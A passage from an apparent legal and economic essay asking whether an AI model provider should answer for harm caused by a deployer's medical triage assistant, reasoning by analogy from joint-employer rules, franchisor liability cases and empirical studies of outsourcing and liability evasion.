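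A narrow test also lets a firm hold its contractors to quality and safety standards without becoming a joint employer of their workers. In *Moreau*, an Air France employee's claim to family leave depended on whether the airline was also a joint employer of its ground-handling contractors' workers. Air France checked that those workers loaded planes safely, but the Ninth Circuit held that this didn't make it their joint employer, and observed that an airline would be remiss not to check. In *Zhao v. Bebe Stores*, a court refused to treat a clothing retailer's monitoring of its supplier's compliance with labour law as evidence of joint employment, because doing so would discourage retailers from monitoring. M might likewise stop looking for dangerous uses of its model if looking made it liable.

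The argument for a broad test is that responsibility should follow power. A right to control workers can influence behaviour even if no one uses it. Leadpoint presumably paid attention to what Browning-Ferris's managers wanted because the managers could send its workers away. The less often they needed to do so, the weaker the evidence of control under a narrow test. A firm with power over the workplace can also often prevent violations, a point the Eleventh Circuit made about businesses that own or control a worksite but leave hiring and supervision to labour contractors.

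Firms can also structure their relationships to fall outside a narrow test. James and Blakely, who advise businesses, write that the 2020 rule "rewards structures" in which the direct employer makes the daily decisions and the client confines itself to objectives and performance standards. This may transfer real authority to the direct employer, or the client may still shape those decisions through a tight budget and a contract it can end at short notice. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to trade unions, objects in *NLRB reinstates 2020 joint employer rule* (2026) that the rule will make it harder for workers to unionise and bargain. It also estimates that the Department's wage proposal could cost at least 595,000 workers $3.7 billion or more a year, according to *New Trump rule to cost workers $3.7 billion yearly* (Gruenberg, 2026).

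The argument about monitoring is persuasive, but it doesn't justify all of the 2020 labour board rule. A legislator could exempt safety checks and still count an unused right to set wages or dismiss workers towards joint employment. The Board's frequent changes to its test weaken the argument from predictability. A firm that signed a ten-year contract in 2014 would have seen the Board adopt a broad test, then a narrow one, then another broad one, which a court annulled.

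### Applying the factors to M and S

To apply the comparison to AI, the assistant's triage work has to stand in for the workers' labour. S corresponds to Leadpoint, which supplied the work and was responsible for it day to day. M corresponds to Browning-Ferris, though here S pays M rather than the reverse.

| Factor in labour law | Closest equivalent for M | Model reached through an interface | Downloaded weights |
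|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring and firing | Granting and suspending access | M can refuse S as a customer or cut it off later | M may be able to end the licence, but the copy keeps working |
| Supervision and schedules | Usage policies, monitoring and updates | M can forbid uses, watch for them, block answers and replace the model | M can forbid uses in the licence but usually can't see or stop them |
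| Pay | Pricing | M sets the price S pays; S sets the price C pays | M may charge a licence fee or nothing |
| Employment records | Logs of requests and answers | M may have them, depending on the contract | S or C has them, if anybody does |

Pricing is the weakest parallel. A wage affects how a worker lives and which jobs he takes, so a firm that sets it has some power over him. M's price is more like the rent on a machine. The price would matter more if M charged so much for long inputs that S shortened the nurses' notes, but even then S would have chosen how to save the money.

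The table leaves out training, although it largely determines how M's model responds. If training counted as supervision, M would be a joint employer of every system built on its model, including those running on downloaded copies, and the tests could no longer distinguish one arrangement from another. It makes more sense to treat training as making a product, and to apply the control tests to what M can do after release.

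Under the labour board's 2020 rule, M would normally not be responsible for a model reached through an interface. M's usage policy would resemble the basic ground rules of a contract, which the rule doesn't count even as indirect control. A right to suspend S that M has never used would not count on its own. The answer might change if M ran a filter that blocked or rewrote some of the assistant's medical answers. Such a filter would affect the work directly, every day, even though nobody at M looks at any particular patient. The labour board's examples involve a manager who either steps in or doesn't, so they offer little guidance on automatic control. With downloaded weights, M would have no continuing control of this kind and would not be responsible under the rule.

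The 2023 rule would probably have covered M in the interface case, because M has the right to change the model and to stop the assistant, and both affect how triage is done. The 2015 Browning-Ferris test supports the same result, though after the appeal the Board would have had to disregard ordinary terms of supply, such as the price and M's promise to keep the service running. The result for downloaded weights is less sensible. If the licence forbids medical use without human review, M has reserved some control on paper, and that might have been enough under the 2023 rule, even though M can't tell whether anyone at C does the review. The dance hall case suggests that courts would be reluctant to go that far.

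The Department's 2026 proposal, which is closest to *Bonnette*, would usually excuse M in both cases. Most of M's usage policy consists of safety and legal requirements, so the policy, M's monitoring of it and the logs M keeps for this purpose wouldn't count. M's published advice on how to write good instructions for the model would be only a recommendation. M would be at risk if it went further, for instance if it decided which clinics S could supply and dictated how the assistant should rank chest pain, and S always complied. M would then resemble the restaurant whose contractor never refused a request.

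The Second Circuit's functional factors are the most favourable to holding M responsible when the model runs on M's computers. S relies on M's equipment, and if the assistant works only with M's model, S can't easily move its business elsewhere. If S can switch to a competitor's model in a week, the case is much weaker. With downloaded weights, S uses its own machines and can keep its copy even if its relationship with M ends, so most of these factors weigh against holding M responsible.

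### Where the comparison fails

Labour law protects a known group of people. Browning-Ferris could count the 240 workers at its plant, and a client worried about unpaid wages can ask to see the payroll. But M may have thousands of customers like S, and it doesn't know who their patients are.

A wage claim also needs no proof that the second firm's control caused the loss. A client that is a joint employer owes the unpaid wages even if it had no part in the decision not to pay them, because the debt is for labour from which it benefited. The kind of control matters much more for the patient's €500,000 claim. M's power to correct a model that it knows to be bad at recognising heart attacks is plainly relevant to a missed heart attack, unlike its power to suspend S for late payment. A court that only counted signs of control could hold M liable because of powers unrelated to the harm, or excuse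 it because the relevant power was the only one it had.

A model is also not a worker. It earns nothing and needs no union, so Congress's purposes in passing both statutes don't apply to it. In one respect M has more control than any employer, because it can replace the model for all its interface customers overnight, and the assistant can't object or resign. Browning-Ferris, by comparison, could speed up the belts in one plant.

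Finally, both statutes protect workers, and the patient is outside the relationship between M and S, so joint-employer status under either statute would not give him a claim for his injury. Even in *Mobley v. Workday*, where a job applicant sued a supplier of screening software under employment discrimination law, the court let the case proceed on the theory that the supplier was the employers' agent. A customer hurt in a franchised restaurant is closer to the patient's position, because he too may want compensation from a company he never dealt with.

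## When does a franchisor answer for harm done by its franchisee?

In a franchise, one firm (the franchisor) licenses its brand and business methods to another (the franchisee), which runs an outlet at its own expense. *Kerl v. Dennis Rasmussen, Inc* (2004), decided by the Supreme Court of Wisconsin, involved a fairly ordinary franchise contract. Dennis Rasmussen's company paid the restaurant chain Arby's $32,500 at the start and 3.5 per cent of its gross sales every month for the right to run a restaurant in Madison, Wisconsin, under the Arby's name.

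Arby's set standards for the building, suppliers, packaging and uniforms, and required the restaurant to follow Arby's operating manual. Rasmussen's company hired the staff and had to carry at least $1 million of liability insurance that also covered Arby's. If the company broke the rules and didn't fix the problem within ten days, Arby's could end the licence. Because the royalty was a share of sales rather than profit, Arby's earned money even if the restaurant made a loss.

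M's licence to S differs importantly from a franchise because S sells the triage assistant under its own name, whereas a franchised restaurant looks to a customer like any other in the chain.

### Control over the practice that caused the harm

A franchisor can be vicariously liable if the franchisee is its actual agent, meaning that the franchisee acts on the franchisor's behalf and under its control. But every franchisor controls its franchisees to some extent. Law360's *Vicarious Liability* (2012) points out that the US Federal Trade Commission's definition of a franchise includes significant control or assistance. If meeting that definition were enough for liability, franchisors would answer for almost everything their franchisees did.

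In *Kerl*, a jail inmate on work release walked out of his shift at the Madison restaurant, crossed the street and shot his former girlfriend, Robin Kerl, and her fiancé, David Jones. Jones died and Kerl was permanently disabled. Kerl and Jones's estate argued that Rasmussen's company had supervised the man carelessly and that Arby's should be held liable for it.

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled for Arby's. It held that a franchisor is vicariously liable only if it controls, or has a right to control, the daily operation of the specific part of the business that allegedly caused the harm. Lawyers call this the instrumentality test. In this case, that part was staff supervision, which the contract left to the franchisee. Arby's could have ended the licence, but the court didn't consider that a power to manage the restaurant's workers. It reasoned that vicarious liability does little to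 improve safety when the liable firm doesn't supervise the work.

Under this test, a right of control counts even if the franchisor never used it, whereas an unused right would not count on its own under the US labour board's 2020 rule on joint employers. But the right must concern the thing that went wrong, so the test fits the patient's claim better than a general list of signs of control does.

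Courts still disagree about how detailed a franchisor's instructions must be to make it liable. In Georgia, a customer caught hepatitis A from food at a Schlotzsky's restaurant. The franchisor had set mandatory standards for food preparation, but the court held that it didn't control how the restaurant carried them out each day. In *Miller v. McDonald's* (1997), a woman bit into a sapphire in a Big Mac. Oregon's appeals court let her claim against McDonald's go to trial because the company prescribed precise methods for handling and preparing food. The Wisconsin court approved of *Miller*'s focus on food preparation but thought the weight it gave to a manual was out of line with most decisions. It is hard to see why the hepatitis case should come out differently from *Miller*, unless the McDonald's manual left the cooks much less to decide.

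Control may not matter if the product was defective. According to the California Bar Journal, US law generally makes both franchisor and franchisee responsible for product-related injuries, while the franchisor's liability for harm caused by a local employee's conduct depends on agency and control. If M's model were a defective product, the patient might therefore have a claim against M without showing that M controlled S.

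### The harassment complaint in Patterson

*Patterson v. Domino's Pizza*, which the Supreme Court of California decided in August 2014, concerned a franchisor that had tried to stay out of its franchisees' personnel problems. Taylor Patterson worked at an outlet owned by Daniel Poff's company. She alleged that an assistant manager groped her and made lewd comments whenever they shared a shift. She told Poff, and her father called Domino's. Domino's area representative, Claudia Lee, told Poff he had to get rid of the man. Poff suspended him and began an investigation, but the man stopped coming to work before Poff reached a conclusion. Patterson sued the assistant manager, Poff's company and Domino's.

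Domino's replied that its standards were meant to give customers a similar experience in every outlet, and that enforcing them was not day-to-day management. Four of the seven judges agreed. They held that a franchisor is liable in such a case only if it has kept or taken on a general right of control over matters such as hiring, supervision, discipline and dismissal. Poff had hired Patterson himself and written his own harassment policy. The majority treated Lee's remark as advice he was free to ignore. Lee was monitoring 101 outlets at the time, which gives some support to Domino's claim that she did not manage any of them.

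Justice Kathryn Werdegar, writing for the three dissenters, mostly accepted the majority's statement of the law but thought a jury should have heard the evidence. Lee had earlier warned Poff that another manager was hurting his franchise, and Poff dismissed that manager a few weeks later. Poff testified that a franchisee who didn't follow Lee's suggestions was "out of business very quickly". Werdegar objected that the majority gave too much weight to a contract designed to shield Domino's. The dissent seems right about this evidence, since the court only had to decide whether it raised a real factual dispute for a jury.

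The choice of defendant may have mattered a lot to Patterson, because Domino's ended the franchise in July 2009 and Poff then apparently filed for bankruptcy.

### When a customer relies on the brand

Apparent agency depends on what the injured person reasonably believed. According to the Supreme Court of California, the supposed principal must have made a representation, and the injured person must have justifiably relied on it and been harmed as a result. A franchisor can therefore be liable even if it had no control over the franchisee.

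*Miller* also involved this kind of claim. The customer said she had gone to the restaurant because she trusted McDonald's reputation, and she assumed that McDonald's ran it. The Oregon court left it to a jury to decide whether McDonald's had created that impression and whether she had relied on it. In *Kaplan v. Coldwell Banker* (1997), a California case about a dishonest estate agent, the court found that the local firm was not the franchisor's actual agent but allowed the apparent-agency claim to continue. Such claims are less common than claims about actual control, according to Schepler and Wolf (2013).

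Elmore (2018), in *Franchise Regulation for the Fissured Economy*, proposes using apparent agency to protect franchise workers as well. A franchisor that trains workers to represent its brand can lead them to believe that it also makes sure their employer obeys the law. Elmore argues that franchisors should be liable when they create that belief, even if they don't meet the tests for joint employment.

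### What franchisors control and what they disclaim

Trademark law gives franchisors a strong reason to keep control, because a trademark owner can lose its rights if it doesn't sufficiently control how licensees use the mark. But liability law discourages them from exercising too much. Emerson (2022), in *Franchisors in a Jam*, writes that franchisors "tread lightly" when they set up oversight, to avoid controlling daily operations.

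A franchisor can try to satisfy both by controlling what protects its brand and revenue while disclaiming control over staff. Domino's contract covered menus, pricing, advertising and audits, and the company required franchisees to buy a computer system that let it track certain sales. But Domino's disclaimed any right or duty to direct franchisees' employees, and its human resources department gave franchisees no guidance on personnel problems. If Poff, the franchisee, had asked for help with the harassment complaint, company policy would have been to tell him to resolve it himself or hire a lawyer.

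Elmore and Griffith (2021), in *Franchisor Power as Employment Control*, examined how fast-food contracts divide power more generally. They started from a trade magazine's list of the top 50 brands and found 44 franchise contracts in public files in Minnesota and Wisconsin, from 2016, the most recent year available. The other brands either didn't franchise or had no contract on file. They then recorded which party could, for example, end the contract, renew it or inspect the business.

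| Provision | Contracts, out of 44 |
|---|---|
| Only the franchisor has a broad power to end the contract | 34 |
| The franchisee has some limited power to end it | 10 |
| Only the franchisor decides on renewal | 41 |
| The franchisor may inspect the outlet | 43 |
| The franchisor may inspect without notice | 22 |
| The franchisor may audit the franchisee's records | 44 |
| The franchisee may not compete after the contract ends | 38 |
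| Monitoring rights exclude matters concerning the franchisee's employees | 2 |

The last row complicates the idea that franchisors simply give up control over staff. Almost all of these brands kept broad rights to look at an outlet's affairs, often including its payroll. What they tend to avoid is responsibility for acting on what they might find. Elmore writes that franchisors don't monitor whether outlets comply with employment law, even though they often supply the personnel policies and software that the outlets use. (The next section deals with how often franchised outlets break the law.)

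A contract can't show how often a franchisor uses its powers, so Elmore and Griffith also reviewed the public records of legal proceedings against McDonald's and Domino's. They found that franchisees often treated the franchisor's recommendations as orders. One Domino's franchisee removed a tip jar after an inspection because he feared Domino's might put all his stores in default. McDonald's was careful not to formally require franchisees to follow its staffing advice, but its representatives assessed staffing levels when they evaluated outlets.

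This evidence is weaker than the contract counts because it comes from two disputes, which may not be typical, and because Elmore had previously worked in the labour bureau of the New York attorney general, whose office sued Domino's. Neither dispute had established liability when the article appeared. The McDonald's case had ended in a settlement, and a trial court had dismissed the suit against Domino's, though the attorney general had appealed.

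Elmore and Griffith also criticise *Salazar v. McDonald's* (2019), in which a franchisee had to use a payroll system that failed to record some of the overtime it owed. The federal appeals court held that McDonald's was not a joint employer and had at most given the franchisee "bad tools or bad advice". M could describe a flawed model in the same way. This defence might work against a claim that M controlled S, but it wouldn't work against a claim that M made the tool carelessly.

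### Applying the instrumentality test to M and S

If a court treated M and S like a franchisor and franchisee, it would first need to identify what S did wrong, and then ask whether M controlled the daily operation of the part of S's business where the wrong occurred.

| M's lever | What M can do when the model runs on its computers | Probable treatment under the test |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal behaviour | Train the model to decline certain medical questions | Control, if a refusal contributed to the harm and S could not change it |
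| Safety filters | Block or alter answers as they pass through | Control over any answer that the filter handles |
| Model updates | Replace the model while S's product is in use | Control, unless S could keep the old version |
| Logging | Record requests and answers | Similar to a right of inspection, so not control by itself |

S controls the parts of the system that affect the patient more directly. It writes the prompt, the standing instructions that accompany each request. It chooses the examples for any further training, even if the training runs on M's computers. It also decides which clinic data reach the model and how the answer appears on screen. M's usage policy may set general standards for these choices, but courts that follow *Kerl* wouldn't count such standards as daily control.

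M would probably be liable in the following case. M requires its emergency-medicine customers to pass every ranking through a filter designed to reduce false alarms. M's staff adjust the filter each day, and S can neither change it nor turn it off. S's tests show that the filter sometimes downgrades heart attacks without chest pain, but S carelessly keeps selling the assistant. One evening the model ranks the man as urgent and the filter changes this to non-urgent. M would answer for S's carelessness because M controlled the final check on rankings, which failed. The patient could claim his €500,000 from M without proving that anybody at M was careless.

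Suppose there is no such filter. The nurse types a long note and mentions the man's jaw pain at the end. S's software cuts every note to a fixed length to save money, so the model never receives that sentence. It gives a reasonable ranking for the symptoms it receives. M's policy requires customers to test medical products, its logs contain the shortened notes, and it could have suspended S at any time, but none of this gives M control over how S prepares the notes. Of the two firms, only S would be liable, though the patient might also have a claim against C.

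Other cases are less clear. Suppose M's model declines to discuss a suspected overdose, and S's screen displays the missing answer as "non-urgent". M controls the refusal and S controls the display, and neither alone would have hurt the patient. The instrumentality test gives no way to divide the loss between them. An update can raise a similar problem if M gives S two weeks to test the new version and S does not.

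If S uses downloaded weights, M would rarely be vicariously liable under this test, because M runs no filter and S can usually change the model's refusal behaviour by further training.

Franchisors reply that setting uniform standards is not daily management. That reply is less convincing for a model that runs on M's computers, because M's filter handles every request from every customer, while Lee could visit only a few of her 101 outlets on any given day.

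### "Powered by" a named model

Suppose S's assistant carries the words "powered by M". This helps the patient very little, because he never saw the screen. He went to C for treatment and relied on C. C might have relied on M's name when it bought the assistant, but that doesn't establish that the patient did.

A person who uses a health app at home has a better argument. If she chose the app because of its "powered by M" badge and followed the app's advice, she relied on M's name directly. She would still have to show that M was responsible for the representation, which is easier if M's licence requires the badge than if S added it without permission.

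"Powered by M" is also ambiguous, because it may mean only that M supplied a component, as a sticker on a laptop names the maker of its processor. A McDonald's customer sees the brand on the building, the menu and the food, and has little reason to think that another company runs the restaurant. An app called "M Health, operated by S" would be closer to the McDonald's case, especially if M's advertising promised safe medical advice. A prominent notice that S alone had designed and tested the medical functions would weaken the claim against M, if users saw it before relying on the app.

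### Would liability discourage safety monitoring?

Under *Kerl*, inspection rights and quality standards don't by themselves make a franchisor vicariously liable, so M could keep logs and look for dangerous uses. M risks that liability if it goes further and operates a safeguard.

Suppose the yearly risk of the accident is 2 per cent, as in the earlier example without precautions. M could run a safety filter for €500 a year that would lower the risk to 1.6 per cent and expected harm by €2,000, so the filter is worth having. Assume that S is at fault in every accident but can't reimburse M. Without the filter, M has no control over the rankings and pays nothing. If M runs the filter, a court might hold it liable for every accident the filter failed to prevent, at an expected cost of €8,000 a year. In that case, M would save €8,500 a year by leaving the filter out.

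*Patterson* limits this incentive a little. The majority wrote that a franchisor with general control over the relevant operations can't escape liability merely by declining to adopt a policy on the conduct in question. But this limit doesn't apply to a franchisor that has avoided general control.

Under a better rule, monitoring S or running a filter to catch dangerous answers would not count as control over S's business, so this safety work would not make M vicariously liable. M would be liable for its own carelessness, including failure to take a reasonable precaution within its power. If M left out the €500 filter, it would owe an average of €2,000 a year in compensation for the accidents the filter would have prevented, so it would install the filter. If it ran the filter carefully, it would not owe anything merely because some accidents still happened. In the earlier case of the filter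 that downgraded heart attacks, the patient would have to prove that M had been careless, which shouldn't be difficult if M had made the change without testing it.

Similar ideas appear in the debate about franchise workers. Elmore and Griffith describe a proposal by the legal scholar Brishen Rogers to make lead firms liable for foreseeable and preventable violations by their subcontractors. Elmore considers Australian legislation as a model for a negligence standard, but prefers apparent agency and misrepresentation because he thinks they are less likely to deter firms too much or too little.

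Causation would again be hard to prove, because this filter would have prevented only one accident in five. But if M or S had kept the request, an expert could run the same notes through the filter and see whether it caught the error. Models can give different answers to the same question, so the expert might need to repeat the test many times, and M would have to preserve the version it was using at the time.

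The rule would also need to cover what M should have known. If only actual knowledge counted, M could protect itself by never reading its logs. A court could ask whether M had ignored complaints or failed to run inexpensive checks that didn't require access to confidential patient notes. If S had downloaded the weights, M could still test the published model and warn S of any dangerous flaw it found.

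## Did firms that moved work outside their boundaries also shed responsibility?

In *The Fissured Workplace* (2014), the economist David Weil argued that large companies had stopped employing many of the people who do their work and had handed the jobs to contractors, agencies and franchisees. These firms compete hard with one another and have little to spare for wages. The large company, or "lead business" in Weil's terms, still controls the result by setting standards, often including detailed rules for how to do the job, and checking that the other firms meet them. JILPT's *Reconsidering the Notion of “Employer” in the Era of Fissured Workplace* (2016), a collection from a Japanese labour research institute, quotes Weil's conclusion that "the actual liability, oversight, and supervision of the workforce" became another organisation's problem.

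This thesis claims that workers do worse once a contractor employs them, and that the lead business escapes responsibility for harm it could have prevented. The two claims need different evidence. A pay cut may show only that workers lost bargaining power, which has little bearing on M, S and the patient. Evidence for the second claim matters more here, because M could gain in the same way from leaving liability with S or C.

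### Pay, wage violations and accidents

Two well-known studies found lower pay in outsourced jobs. *Does Outsourcing Reduce Wages in the Low-Wage Service Occupations?* (Dube and Kaplan, 2010) compared US janitors and security guards who worked for contractors with those employed directly by the businesses they served. In the 1980s and 1990s, contractors paid janitors 4 to 7 per cent less and guards 8 to 24 per cent less. *The Rise of Domestic Outsourcing and the Evolution of the German Wage Structure* (Goldschmidt and Schmieder, 2017) used German social security records to follow cleaning, security, catering and logistics jobs that moved to contractors. Wages in those jobs fell by about 10 to 15 per cent relative to similar jobs that stayed in-house.

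Both studies suggest that the workers had been receiving a share of a prosperous firm's profits and lost it when they left the payroll. This finding concerns bargaining power and doesn't show that firms shed liability, because a contractor's lower but lawful wages create no liability for the lead business to escape.

Violations of wage law offer more direct evidence. Ji and Weil (2009), in *Does Ownership Structure Influence Regulatory Behavior?*, examined 1,768 US Department of Labor investigations of outlets of the 20 largest fast-food brands between 2001 and 2005. About 40 per cent of the investigations found a minimum wage or overtime violation. On average, franchised outlets owed their workers about $1,000 more than outlets owned by the brand's own company. After adjusting for brand, location, number of employees and other differences, Ji and Weil estimated the gap at $4,265, more than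 three times the average amount owed in the whole sample ($1,350).

The $4,265 estimate is larger than the actual gap in money owed because it comes from a Tobit model, which estimates an underlying tendency to underpay that can go below zero for outlets that comply comfortably. The unadjusted averages, about $1,400 for franchised outlets and $380 for company-owned ones, give a better idea of the money involved. However, franchisees owned about 95 per cent of the outlets in the sample, so the company-owned average rests on only about 90 outlets. Inspectors also mostly go where they expect trouble or a worker has complained.

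Ji and Weil attribute the gap mainly to reputation. A scandal at one outlet can hurt sales across the chain, which costs the brand's owner more than the franchisee who caused it. Royalties based on sales also give franchisees a strong reason to cut costs. But each owner was liable for its own workers' wages, so the comparison doesn't test what happens when a firm escapes liability. It does suggest that a legal duty has less effect on an owner with less to lose, which is a concern for any rule that leaves S alone responsible.

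Easton, Noack and Vosko (2020), in *Are franchisees more prone to employment standards violations than other businesses?*, found in Ontario government records that franchisees were more likely than other businesses to break employment rules and less likely to repay the money they owed. The differences varied a lot by industry. In two of the seven industry groups, franchisees were only marginally more likely to commit a violation of any kind.

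Outsourcing can also lead to physical harm. The Upjohn Institute, a US centre for employment research, describes research in which outsourcing hospital cleaning led to more infections, endangering patients and other staff. It also describes a 1995 study by James Rebitzer of safety in the petrochemical industry. Plant managers left the training of contract workers mainly to the contractors to avoid liability, even though the contractors trained them less well than the plants did. The managers had reason to worry about liability. After an accident, lawyers often try to prove that the plant was the injured worker's real employer, because it usually has more money than the contractor. M would face much the same choice about a safety filter if providing one might make it liable for S's accidents.

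### Did firms outsource danger to avoid paying for it?

Some hazards cause disease only decades after exposure. A large company that expects claims for such diseases could hand the dangerous task to a small firm, which might have closed by the time anyone fell ill. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for signs of this in the number of small firms entering the US economy between 1967 and 1980. In a related book chapter, they argue that changes in liability rules in the early 1970s gave companies a reason to spin off hazardous activities, and link those changes to the entry of small corporations in risky sectors. Their best-known estimate is that the incentive to evade liability increased the number of small US corporations by about 20 per cent.

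That is a very large effect, but the evidence for it is indirect, because a count of new firms doesn't show whether a larger company handed them its dangerous work. In *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, Alberini and Austin (2002) studied toxic releases in US states that adopted strict liability at different times. Strict liability made releases less frequent and less severe. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes because their limited assets partly protected them from claims, but the number of small firms had not necessarily grown.

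A study of a single court decision gives clearer evidence. US law can make the companies responsible for a toxic site pay to clean it up, at an average cost of $43 million for sites on the government's priority list. If the responsible company is an insolvent subsidiary, its parent may have to pay instead. Some federal appeals courts used to hold the parent liable if it had "actual control" of the subsidiary, or merely the "ability to control" it. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected both tests and held that a parent is liable as an operator only if it directly operated the polluting facility.

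Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in regions where *Bestfoods* had narrowed parents' liability with plants in regions whose courts already used a narrow test. The data covered 6,953 parent companies. Over the five years after the ruling, toxic ground pollution at the first group rose by 5 to 9 per cent relative to the second. They also made 15 to 17 per cent fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution. Output and employment hardly changed, so the extra pollution seems to have come from weaker prevention rather than more production.

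The increase came mainly from financially weaker subsidiaries. This fits Shavell's account of firms that can't pay for all the harm they cause, because a parent's liability matters only when its subsidiary runs out of money. Share prices of the most exposed parents also rose by about 1 per cent around the court hearing, which suggests that investors valued the protection.

Pollution went up after the Supreme Court discarded both tests of control, which bears directly on the dispute over reserved control in labour law. But a parent can cut the prevention budget of a subsidiary it owns. M doesn't own S and can't do that, so the effect on S's precautions could be smaller. M's own testing is more at risk, because M sets the budget for it.

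### When lead firms had to pay for their contractors

After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress greatly expanded liability for spills, and many states passed laws allowing unlimited liability. *Liability and Organizational Choice* (Brooks, 2002) found that the large oil companies then carried a larger share of crude oil themselves, though industry observers had expected them to leave shipping to small operators with old vessels and few assets. Roughly the 20 largest companies carried 29 per cent of US domestic waterborne crude oil by weight in 1989 and 62 per cent in 1990. Their share stayed at around two-thirds until the data end in 1996.

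Brooks explains why with a numerical model. A company can do a job itself or give it to a contractor with assets of 500. The job is worth 100 if it goes well. An accident makes it worth nothing and also does 1,000 of damage. Careful work costs 10 and carries a 1 per cent risk of an accident, while careless work costs 2 and carries a 2 per cent risk.

If the company does the job itself, it takes care and expects to make 79. If the contractor does it carelessly, the two firms together expect to make 86, because the contractor can pay for only about half of the damage. Contracting out is more profitable if the company is safe from claims. Keeping the job becomes more profitable once the chance that the company will have to pay what the contractor can't exceeds 70 per cent, or 57 per cent if the damage doubles to 2,000. Heavier liability can therefore lead a company to contract out dangerous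 work or to keep it, depending on whether the company has to answer for its contractor.

The shipping figures do not fit the model neatly. The companies' share of shipments more than doubled within a year, but their share of US tanker capacity was 30 per cent in 1990 and reached only 32 per cent by 1992. Brooks attributes the delay to the cost of adding and removing ships. Even so, the sudden jump in their share of shipments is hard to explain entirely by a federal law passed in August 1990.

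South Korea provides a more direct test of extended liability. In 2017, it made manufacturers responsible for the safety of contractors' employees working on site at establishments with more than 500 workers. Ha (2021), in *Outsourcing Workplace Safety*, compared establishments just above and just below that threshold, which should otherwise have been similar.

Firms above the threshold reduced their use of contract workers by 14 to 18 per cent, depending on the estimate, and didn't hire more staff of their own. Instead, their existing production staff worked 2.8 per cent longer hours, and total employment fell by 1.3 per cent. The firms spent more on safety, and injuries and deaths fell. Their profitability dropped by 2.7 percentage points, and they invested less. Ha concludes that firms had been outsourcing dangerous jobs to avoid their safety duties.

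The change in the use of contractors is probably a firmer result than the drop in injuries and deaths. For every 10,000 workers, Ha estimates 0.46 fewer injuries and 0.09 fewer deaths. The data include 122 establishments with 500 to 650 workers each. If they averaged 550, the total reduction would be about three injuries and less than one death. The new law also required firms to investigate and monitor working conditions, and a government agency began publicly naming firms whose contract workers got hurt. The improvement could have come from those inspections or fear of bad publicity, as well as from liability.

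### What AI developers consider their responsibility

In interviews, AI developers also tended to place responsibility elsewhere. Widder and Nafus (2023) interviewed engineers who build AI components, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarises their finding that people took responsibility only for the parts they directly controlled. *Thinking Upstream* (2023) reports that developers near the top of the chain thought their work too "general purpose" to need ethical scrutiny, while those further down felt unequipped to fix the problems they had inherited. In the triage example, M's engineers would regard heart attacks as S's concern, and S's engineers would say that they can't repair M's model.

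The attitude that responsibility lies mainly with users is older than today's general-purpose models. In the interviews for *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), developers ultimately left the main responsibility to their users, although one developer of healthcare AI felt directly responsible for the well-being of some users, more so than the others did. The developers tended to think about responsibility in terms of contracts, customers and legislation rather than ethics.

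None of this establishes that anyone was trying to avoid liability. An engineer at M who says she can't foresee how a clinic will use the model may well be right. The interviews also concern what engineers believe, and their employers' lawyers may see things differently. Problems between the parts can go unnoticed without anyone planning to evade responsibility. In that case, the patient's heart attack would still have been missed, but the remedy might be a duty to share information rather than a stricter rule on who pays.

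Hopkins and colleagues argue that AI supply chains have grown without much shared planning, and that this has encouraged assumptions of minimal responsibility, which benefit the more powerful participants. They infer this from how the chains work and do not measure firms' conduct. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of research, still lists tracing responsibility from model providers through vendors to deployers as future work.

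### What companies told investors about AI risks

Companies' reports to investors are also evidence, because companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important and can face liability for misleading statements. For *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed AI systems involved in at least one incident.

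They used language models to sort the incidents and the warnings in the filings into 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, they could check whether a company had disclosed the relevant type of risk beforehand and whether it did so in its next report.

| Disclosed before the incident? | Disclosed afterwards? | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 845 (44.5%) |
| No | Yes | 99 (5.2%) |
| Yes | No | 7 (0.4%) |
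| No | No | 950 (50.0%) |

Disclosure depended heavily on the kind of harm. Companies disclosed the relevant risk type, before or after the incident, for 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security flaws. They did so for only 2 per cent of what Allmendinger and colleagues call social system harms, such as disinformation, damage to news media and concentration of power. For example, filings by Google's parent company, Alphabet, already covered the relevant type of risk when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die. But when changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent, neither the previous filing nor the next one included a matching risk. A wrong ranking by S's triage assistant would probably count as a system failure, the kind of harm for which companies disclosed the risk more often.

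Overall, the share of incidents involving a type of risk that a company never disclosed fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026, but for social system harms it has stayed close to 100 per cent.

These omissions are weak evidence of evasion. The rules require companies to disclose what matters to investors, so a company may properly leave out a harm that costs it nothing. Allmendinger and colleagues could see what companies disclosed but not what the incidents cost them, and they don't treat the omissions as legal violations. Disclosing a risk also doesn't mean accepting responsibility for it. A general warning that AI can make mistakes may help a company defend itself against its shareholders, but it doesn't help an injured patient.

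The results partly fit the idea that companies attend to harms they may have to pay for. Social system harms usually fall on the general public, so hardly anyone can sue over them. But people harmed by discrimination or privacy violations can sometimes claim compensation, and in more than half of those incidents the company never disclosed that type of risk. Company size may partly explain this, because an incident that is serious for its victims can be trivial for a company as large as Amazon or Apple.

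Companies had disclosed the risk type beforehand in 58 per cent of incidents where they provided the system, but in only 24 per cent where they just deployed it. One might expect the reverse if providers were quietly leaving responsibility to their customers. However, a few companies account for most of the disclosures. Tesla had previously disclosed the risk type for 93 per cent of its incidents, so the gap may reflect which companies happen to be providers.

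The study provides even less information about how M and S divide responsibility. Its main analysis links each incident to the firms that provided or deployed the finished system and leaves out suppliers of components such as general-purpose models, although including them didn't change the results. It also excludes companies that had no shares registered in the US. One of these, OpenAI, was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

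### The richer firm is often upstream

In most of the outsourcing cases above, the buyer was the richer firm. Oil companies hired shipowners, and Korean manufacturers hired contractors, so the work and the liability moved together from a richer firm to a poorer one. In AI, the richer firm is often the supplier, M, although a large software company may play S's part, or a hospital group may buy from a start-up that trained its own small model. Where M is the richer firm, a rule that holds only the party closest to the patient liable will often leave the loss with a firm that can't pay it.

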